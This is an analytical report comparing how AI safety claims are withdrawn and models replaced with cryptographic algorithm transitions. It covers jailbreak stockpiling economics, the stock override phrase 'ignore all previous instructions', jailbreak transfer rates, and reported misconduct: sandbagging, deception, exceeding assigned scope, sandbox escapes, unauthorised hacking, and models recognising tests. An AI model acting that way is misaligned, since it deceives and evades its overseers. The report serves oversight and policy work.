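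Software security has an older compromise, in which researchers traditionally stayed silent about a flaw for a few months, then published. Since 1988 CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of flaws, passed them to the affected companies, and published advisories once fixes are out. Anthropic has adopted something close to this for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC.

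Better reporting channels won't help with attackers who keep quiet on purpose. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, works out when it would pay them to wait. A jailbreak becomes less likely to work over time, but if it survives, it unlocks more capable models. Suppose its chance of still working halves every *h* months, and its value grows by one unit each time model capabilities double, which takes *τ* months. The expected value of waiting *w* months is

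*U*(*w*) = 2^(−*w*/*h*) × (1 + *w*/*τ*),

which is highest at

*w* = *h* / ln 2 − *τ*,

or at zero if that is negative.

The post uses METR's estimate that capabilities double about every 4.3 months. If a jailbreak has a half-life of a year, an attacker gains most by waiting about 13 months to use it, which nearly doubles its expected value. If the half-life is under three months, the attacker gains most by using it immediately. Quick repairs therefore give attackers a reason to use their jailbreaks early, which reveals them.

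The post gives no direct evidence that attackers are stockpiling jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. Cryptographers face the same problem. In the 1970s, IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request until academics independently published it around 1990. But a more capable model makes an old jailbreak more valuable, which a new cipher does not do for an old attack.

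### Safety cases that developers keep up to date

A developer that cannot set a reliable withdrawal date in advance can keep checking whether the argument for safety still holds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why traditional safety cases can stay largely unchanged for long periods. Engineers design an aircraft or reactor to a specification and analyse its known hazards, so the argument mostly holds until the next design change or certification. AI developers, by contrast, discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and its behaviour varies with prompts and settings.

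Lee and colleagues propose dynamic safety cases, which link each claim to measurements that developers keep updating. One tool would help the developer build the case and record each version. A second would let a regulator or accredited assessor check it, and a shared registry would store the approved versions for later audits.

Suppose a developer argues that a jailbreak would not help anyone build a weapon, because building one takes at least 21 days and the company repairs jailbreaks within 7. A system monitoring the safety case would track repair times. If the average rose to 30 days, it would flag the claim about repairs, and then the main claim that depends on it. The developer would learn that the argument had failed without anyone having to find a new jailbreak.

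Lee and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Many AI systems have no settled standard of correct behaviour, so developers may argue only that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which nobody formally certified either. A hospital or government office may build its system on another company's model, which can change without notice, so the system's owner cannot freeze the version that the assessor approved. A dynamic case responds only to the measurements it includes, and somebody still has to decide how far a number may move before the claim is withdrawn. If a model recognises the tests, frequent updates will only add more misleading results.

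### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI offers a fixed test instead, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model fails if any known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks can reliably get operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers already protect their own products against these attacks with publicly described defences. A model that fails therefore lacks protection its developer could have added, and Timm and colleagues treat failure as proof that its safeguards fall short of the state of the art.

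Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Timm and colleagues write that passing "does not guarantee a secure model", since the standard leaves out some kinds of harm and some jailbreaks, including those that adapt to the model's replies. Suppose half of all models are weak, and 60% of weak models but only 1% of strong ones fail the test. A model that fails then has a 98% chance of being weak, while one that passes still has a 29% chance.

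The standard could work well as a trigger for withdrawing a claim, because a developer cannot easily argue that it was unable to use a well-known defence. FAR.AI plans to add attacks as methods develop, so an unchanged model could pass one edition and fail the next. Any pass therefore needs an edition number and a date. The standard is less useful if every developer has the same weakness, because a minimum based on common practice cannot show that common practice is too weak. NIST, by contrast, can reject all the algorithms in a competition if none meets the required security level.

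### An illustrative withdrawal rule

This invented rule combines these ideas for one misuse claim. The developer claims that testers who spend $5,000 attacking version 3.1 of its model, with the filters on, will not find a jailbreak that works on more than 75% of a secret set of biological-weapons requests. An independent body holds the requests and employs the testers. The developer may suspend the claim at any time, but only the independent body may restore it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have proposed a clearinghouse that could do much of the independent body's work, grading reports by a shared standard and notifying affected companies and governments.

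| Trigger | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak, whatever it cost to find | Two of three specialists agree that it passes 75% | Suspension within a day, and withdrawal after 14 days without a successful repair |
| A changed system | Any change to the model, its filters or its standing instructions | No claim for the new version until it passes a retest |
| A better attacker | A new downloadable model more capable than the testers' best, or a new published method | Retest within 30 days |
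| Greater potential harm | A trial in which jailbroken replies help people more than the developer assumed | A higher budget than $5,000, and a retest |
| Damaged evidence | A leak of the requests, or graders who miss more than 10% of known jailbreaks | Suspension until the body replaces the requests or graders |
| Expiry | 90 days since the last full test | The claim lapses |

Any working jailbreak counts against the claim, even one that cost more than $5,000, because the next person can use it for almost nothing. Suppose a researcher reports one on 10 February, the specialists confirm it on the 12th, and the body suspends the claim on the 13th. The developer blocks the prompt on the 20th, but the body then tries 30 variations on the same idea and finds that four still work. If the developer has not dealt with those four by 27 February, the body withdraws the claim. The developer may still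 offer the model but can no longer cite the claim as evidence that the model is safe. This process does not address whether users have a safer model to move to.

The body can base the expiry period on past experience. If new universal jailbreaks arrive at random, on average once every *m* days, the chance that at least one arrives within *T* days is

1 − e^(−*T*/*m*).

If jailbreaks that make a claim false appear once a year on average, the claim has about a 22% chance of becoming false within 90 days. To keep that chance to 10%, the claim would have to expire after about 38 days. Automated tests can be repeated that often, but tests that take weeks of specialists' time may not be. The average interval, *m* in the formula, can be estimated only from jailbreaks that people have found and reported, so the true interval is probably shorter.

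### Where the rule could fail

If an attacker follows the blog post's advice and holds a jailbreak for 13 months, the claim could be renewed four times in that period. Each full test gives the body another chance to find the weakness, but $5,000 of testing may not reproduce a jailbreak that took a skilled team months to find. Non-disclosure agreements would make this worse if they prevent researchers who report a jailbreak to the developer from telling anyone else, because the body would never learn that the claim has failed. The rule must therefore require developers to forward every report to the body or let researchers do so.

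Frequent updates cause a different problem. If the developer changes its filters every week and a retest takes ten days, no version will ever have a valid claim. Exempting small changes would solve this, but somebody would have to decide which changes are small. The developer knows the most about the changes and also has the most to gain from calling them small.

A rule could also be too sensitive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government shut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow set of cyber requests. Under the illustrative rule, a jailbreak that narrow would not count. Ignoring it would avoid an overreaction if the requests were harmless, but would be a mistake if even one of them could cause serious damage.

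The trigger for greater harm relies on measuring what the model can do, and that measurement will be too low if the model underperforms on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra could when told to. If a model did this without being told to, the body might leave the budget at $5,000 long after it should have raised it.

A misalignment claim would need a different rule, because outsiders cannot refute it by reporting a jailbreak. The body could suspend such a claim whenever a model mentions being tested in more than, say, 10% of samples. GPT-6 Astra would have exceeded that limit four times over in Apollo's tests, but a model that still suspected a test and stopped mentioning it would pass.

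## Is there anything to switch to when a claim fails?

Government agencies can stop using RSA because other algorithms can sign their documents and protect their keys. If there were no others, a deadline for dropping RSA would force them to choose between a weak algorithm and none at all. When an AI safety claim fails, the model's users need to know whether another model can do the same work without the same fault.

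### What makes an algorithm replaceable

Replacing an algorithm is fairly safe if the new one has the same interface, has survived serious attempts to break it, and relies on different mathematics from the old one. NIST's backup for ML-KEM nearly meets all three conditions.

ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over a public network. Every such mechanism has the same three operations:

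1. The receiver generates a public key and a private key.
2. The sender uses the public key to produce a fresh secret and a ciphertext that hides it.
3. The receiver uses the private key to recover the same secret from the ciphertext.

A browser can call these operations regardless of the mathematics behind them. Engineers can also easily check that a replacement works, because both sides must end up with the same secret.

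In March 2025 NIST chose another key encapsulation mechanism, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM (NIST, 2025). HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead of the lattices used in ML-KEM. Dustin Moody, who heads NIST's post-quantum project, wanted a fallback in case ML-KEM proved vulnerable, but told organisations to keep moving to ML-KEM. HQC needs more computing resources, so it is not the first choice.

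Suppose each algorithm has a 5% chance of a serious break in the next 20 years. If the breaks are independent, the chance that both algorithms fail is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

If the backup were another lattice algorithm, one discovery might break both, and the figure could be close to 5%. HQC could still fail independently. Like HQC, McEliece relies on error-correcting codes, and as of August 2026 cryptographers had not settled whether a proposed attack on McEliece worked.

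HAWK was easy to give up because its weakness came from a symmetry in its own lattice. Anthropic reported that the attack did not affect the other candidates or lattice cryptography in general. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there was nothing to migrate.

### The cost of changing algorithms

Replacing an algorithm is harder than the phrase "drop-in replacement" suggests. According to NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025), a typical transition is costly and slow, disrupts operations, and makes it harder for systems to work together. NIST therefore encourages crypto agility, the ability to replace algorithms in software and equipment while keeping those systems secure and running.

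Size is one obstacle to switching. A signature from ECDSA P-256, a common elliptic-curve scheme, takes 64 bytes. Regenscheid gives 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, about 38 times as many. The public key grows from 64 bytes to 1,312. This hardly matters for a payment order, but Regenscheid expects significant problems where bandwidth is scarce, as in satellite navigation and messages between vehicles. A car broadcasting ten signed messages a second would send about 24 kilobytes of signatures per second instead of 640 bytes.

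SecurityWeek describes FALCON, another signature algorithm that NIST has selected, as the recommended choice where ML-DSA's signatures are too large. But FALCON relies on lattices, as ML-DSA does. SLH-DSA, the backup, uses different mathematics, but its signatures are larger and it is slower.

Progress also varies by system. By March 2026 many websites and browsers had adopted hybrid key exchange, which combines an older method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. Work on post-quantum signatures for DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address system, was stalled, according to Regenscheid. NIST did not expect to finish the HQC standard until 2027. If someone broke ML-KEM before then, the older method in hybrid key exchange would still protect its users against ordinary computers.

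Cryptographic transitions can therefore take a decade or more, but afterwards the bank can still sign its payment orders and the hospital can still send its files. Developers can often replace an AI model much faster, but the replacement may not be able to do the same work.

### Going back to an earlier version

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

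The older version was a good substitute because it did nearly the same work, people had already used it widely, and the update had made the fault much worse. Users lost some of the update's intended improvements, including better use of memory and more recent data. They had also used the faulty model for several days.

OpenAI's tests had missed the fault. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI also had no sycophancy threshold for the restored version to meet. It could return to a version that users had found more acceptable, but it had much less evidence for that version than NIST has for AES.

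Restoring an earlier version does not help if the fault is older than the update. "Ignore all previous instructions" worked against OpenAI's leading models for nearly two years, so going back one version would not have stopped it. An old version also has to withstand attackers whose tools have improved since its developer first tested it.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, the substitute for some requests. Filters check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. If a filter detects one, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

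The average is a poor measure of the effect on the people who lose most. If biologists made up 3% of sessions and all of those sessions switched to the weaker model, the overall rate could still be below 5%. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from autumn 2026, still advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. By then, the newer Opus 5 was answering the redirected biology requests, while Opus 4.8 still handled requests about offensive hacking.

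Routing changes which model answers, but it still relies on the filter to detect dangerous requests, so a jailbreak that gets past the filter reaches Fable 5 itself. Outside testers in a reward programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

The weaker model also needs its own evidence. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 in any of their five fields, even when an expert chose the combinations. That makes it a credible substitute against the attacks they tried. It should also do less damage if someone jailbreaks it, because it is less capable.

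Developers who build on Anthropic's programming interface have to set up this switch themselves, or a blocked request just stops. A language model's interface is even simpler than a key encapsulation mechanism's, since text goes in and text comes out, but it does not specify what the text should achieve. An engineer can change one model's name to another's in a minute and then spend weeks finding out which tasks no longer work.

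### Adding another safeguard

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available to selected organisations. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models were unaffected, but they were not equivalent to the suspended ones. In ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a user described a software project that stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate on it.

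The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor. But if its results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take this ability away from anyone who could use another model.

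Anthropic restored general access on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Suppose users send 10 million harmless coding requests a day and attackers try the technique 1,000 times. A filter that stops 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags an extra 0.1% of harmless requests would block 990 attacks and interrupt 10,000 harmless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each attack could do.

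An extra filter lets users keep the model, but the 99% figure applies only to a known technique. As with a second algorithm, how much the filter helps against new techniques depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the existing filters. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if their mistakes were independent, but 5% if they missed the same attacks.

Timm and colleagues recommend separately checking the user's input, the model's reasoning, its internal signals and its output. An input filter may miss a request written in an obscure code, while an output filter catches the plain-language answer. But an attacker who knows this can ask for the answer in code too. Hybrid key exchange has a firmer basis, because cryptographers can combine two secrets so that learning one does not reveal the final key.

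### Keeping a model back

A developer that finds a fault before release can keep its current model in service. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done.

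Users had never had GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody needed to migrate when OpenAI canceled it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that people had expected the model to be much better at completing tasks without human help. That was probably its main attraction, but a model that works alone for longer also has more chances to exceed its instructions unnoticed. OpenAI released a different successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

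Of these options, holding a model back is closest to NIST's treatment of HAWK, since in both cases testers found the fault before the public depended on the system. However, the remaining model, GPT-6 Astra, was less reassuring than the remaining signature candidates, because it had carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had good reason to prefer it to GPT-6.1 Astra, but that comparison did not establish that GPT-6 Astra was safe.

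### Changing supplier

A customer can also switch to another company's model. Governments sometimes do this for reasons other than a failed safety test. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos on 3 September 2026. A customer that switches has to repeat its own tests, because instructions that worked well on one model may work badly on another. It also has to learn what the new supplier's filters block, how long the supplier keeps data and how quickly it fixes faults.

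When a misuse claim fails, whether switching models helps depends on whether the customer or the public is at risk. A bank that wants its customer-service program to resist planted instructions can protect itself by switching to a more robust model. But if the danger is that a stranger will use a model to build a weapon, the bank's switch does little to protect the public. Timm and colleagues point out that attackers turned away by one model can try another. In their chemistry tests, Grok 4.5 was cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so withdrawing Gemini would have achieved little while Grok was available, unless the attacker needed something that only Gemini could do.

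Other suppliers may have similar trouble with misalignment. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's agents had breached internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta had separately reported models escaping from sandboxes, the closed-off systems used for testing. AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

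Those counts depend on how many tests each model took and what opportunities it had, so they don't necessarily favour OpenAI. A customer who switched supplier because of the August figures might have had reason to switch back after GPT-6 Astra's results in September.

### Weaknesses that carry over

A backup is most useful when the attack that defeats the first system fails against it. FAR.AI's tests give some idea of how often this happens. Its expert had not tailored the 500 hand-picked combinations to any one model, and in at least one field 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since these add up to 616, at least

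385 + 231 − 500 = 116

combinations must have worked on both, though not necessarily in the same field. If success on one model had told the attacker nothing about success on the other, the expected overlap would have been about 178. The totals alone therefore cannot show whether the two models are weak for the same reasons. But someone who moved from one to the other would still have been exposed to at least 116 of the same attacks.

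None of the 500 attacks worked universally on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so models do not have to share weaknesses. On this evidence, either of those two models could substitute for Grok or Gemini. It is harder to say whether they could replace each other, because FAR.AI found no attack that worked universally on one and could be tested on the other.

Attackers can develop a method on one model and use it on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues got a 15% success rate on Qwen3-8B with attacks they developed on a much smaller model. Some attacks may carry over because developers often train models in similar ways and on similar text. Cryptographers can see that ML-KEM and HQC rely on different mathematical problems, but nobody can inspect two language models and say with comparable confidence that their refusals will fail for different reasons.

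A newer model from the same company is not always safer. Grok 4.3's universal biology jailbreaks no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields, and random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall than for Grok 4.3. Switching to Grok 4.5 would not have helped someone worried about hacking. It would have made sense for someone worried about biology, though the grader tended to miss biology jailbreaks.

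Further training can have equally mixed effects. Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

| Model | Gradient-based | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, after the first stage of training | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu3-8B, after the last stage | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

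Tulu3 became easier to attack by every method. For Qwen3-4B, the extra safety training made rewritten requests less effective but nearly doubled the success rate of gradient-based attacks. Which version of Qwen3-4B is the better replacement therefore depends on which attack the user is worried about. Both models are small, so the figures may not carry over to the leading commercial models. The results are still a good reason to test a successor on the exact claim that failed.

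### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o's earlier version in a day because it controlled the computers running the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. They can release a safer version later but cannot delete the copies people already have. People can also remove the safeguards from their own copies, as Panfilov and colleagues did with 22 models.

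Nobody can recall a published cipher either, but an obsolete cipher mainly endangers people who still use it or whose old messages an attacker has stored, while a model that can help with a cyberattack endangers people who have never used it. Even if every law-abiding user switched to a safer model, an attacker could keep using the old one, so switching would not protect the other users from that kind of harm. They could only strengthen their defences or try to stop the attacker in some other way.

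Law-abiding users benefit from having their own copy of a model. A hospital can test one version and keep running it without a supplier suddenly changing or withdrawing it. Its safety case may then stay valid for longer, provided staff limit who can use the model and keep checking it against new attacks. But the hospital will have trouble when it needs to replace the model.

On 20 November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report about American companies' use of downloadable Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairs compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight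 AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the committees' warning that removing Chinese models once they are established would also take several years. The committees' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which used the models for work such as customer assistance and coding.

The forecast of several years is based on hardware and is probably too long for many individual companies. Carriers had to replace physical equipment, but a software team can connect a different model fairly quickly. The forecast is more plausible for the economy as a whole. The investigators found that much of the use was hard to track, and a company cannot replace a model it does not know it has. Companies may also have trained a model further on their own data, and would have to repeat that training and their tests with the new model.

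The investigators also concluded that the United States had no competitive downloadable alternative at the price and performance companies wanted. A company could pay more for a hosted American model, but it would lose control over which version it runs, and perhaps the privacy of keeping its data on its own machines. The chairs were mainly concerned about Chinese control and security, not a failed safety claim. Still, the findings show how cost and the lack of an equivalent product can keep people using a model after they have been warned against it.

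### Switching, accepting the risk or stopping

A simple comparison helps to show when a replacement is worth having. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the yearly chances of a serious accident with the old and new systems, *H* the cost of that accident, *V*₁ and *V*₂ what the two systems are worth to their users each year, and *S* the cost of switching, spread over the years of use. Switching pays if

(*r*₁ − *r*₂) × *H* > (*V*₁ − *V*₂) + *S*.

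Two signature algorithms do the same job, so their values, *V*₁ and *V*₂, are almost equal, and the decision depends mostly on the risk and the cost of the transition. For AI models, the difference in value can be the largest term.

Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, and switching to a weaker model would reduce the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. The reduction is worth $15 million a year. If users lose $8 million a year in useful work and the switch costs $3 million, the company should switch. If users lose $20 million, it should look for another remedy or decide whether the model is worth using. But reasonable readers of a safety case can disagree about the risk by a factor of ten. If the two chances are really 0.2% and 0.05%, the benefit falls to $1.5 million a year, and switching no longer pays even if users lose only $8 million.

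The formula also leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed. A company and its customers get most of the value from a powerful model, while strangers may suffer most of the harm. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected that a private company should not be responsible for that decision. The objection is strongest when no good substitute exists, because the company then has the most to lose by stopping.

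A substitute usually exists when a fault is new, limited to certain subjects or absent from another tested model. OpenAI could go back to the earlier GPT-4o, and Anthropic could redirect biology requests, because in each case another model could do much of the work. The replacement only has to be safer on the claim that failed, without creating a worse risk elsewhere.

No substitute exists when the dangerous ability is also the one that users need. GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems, which is useful to people repairing those systems and to people attacking them. A model without that ability is safer but cannot do the repair work. There is also no substitute if every sufficiently capable model has the same weakness. Changing models then takes time and money without reducing the risk much, so the remaining choice is to accept the risk or stop using these models.

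Developers can restrict access to a model without withdrawing it entirely. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Astra only to businesses so that those businesses could deal with vulnerabilities. Such limits reduce the number of possible attackers, but they also exclude many legitimate users and do little about a model that misbehaves on its own. To address that risk, a developer may have to stop using the model internally or stop training it. Jackson noted that OpenAI had recently paused development of some models over concerns like those about GPT-6.1 Astra.
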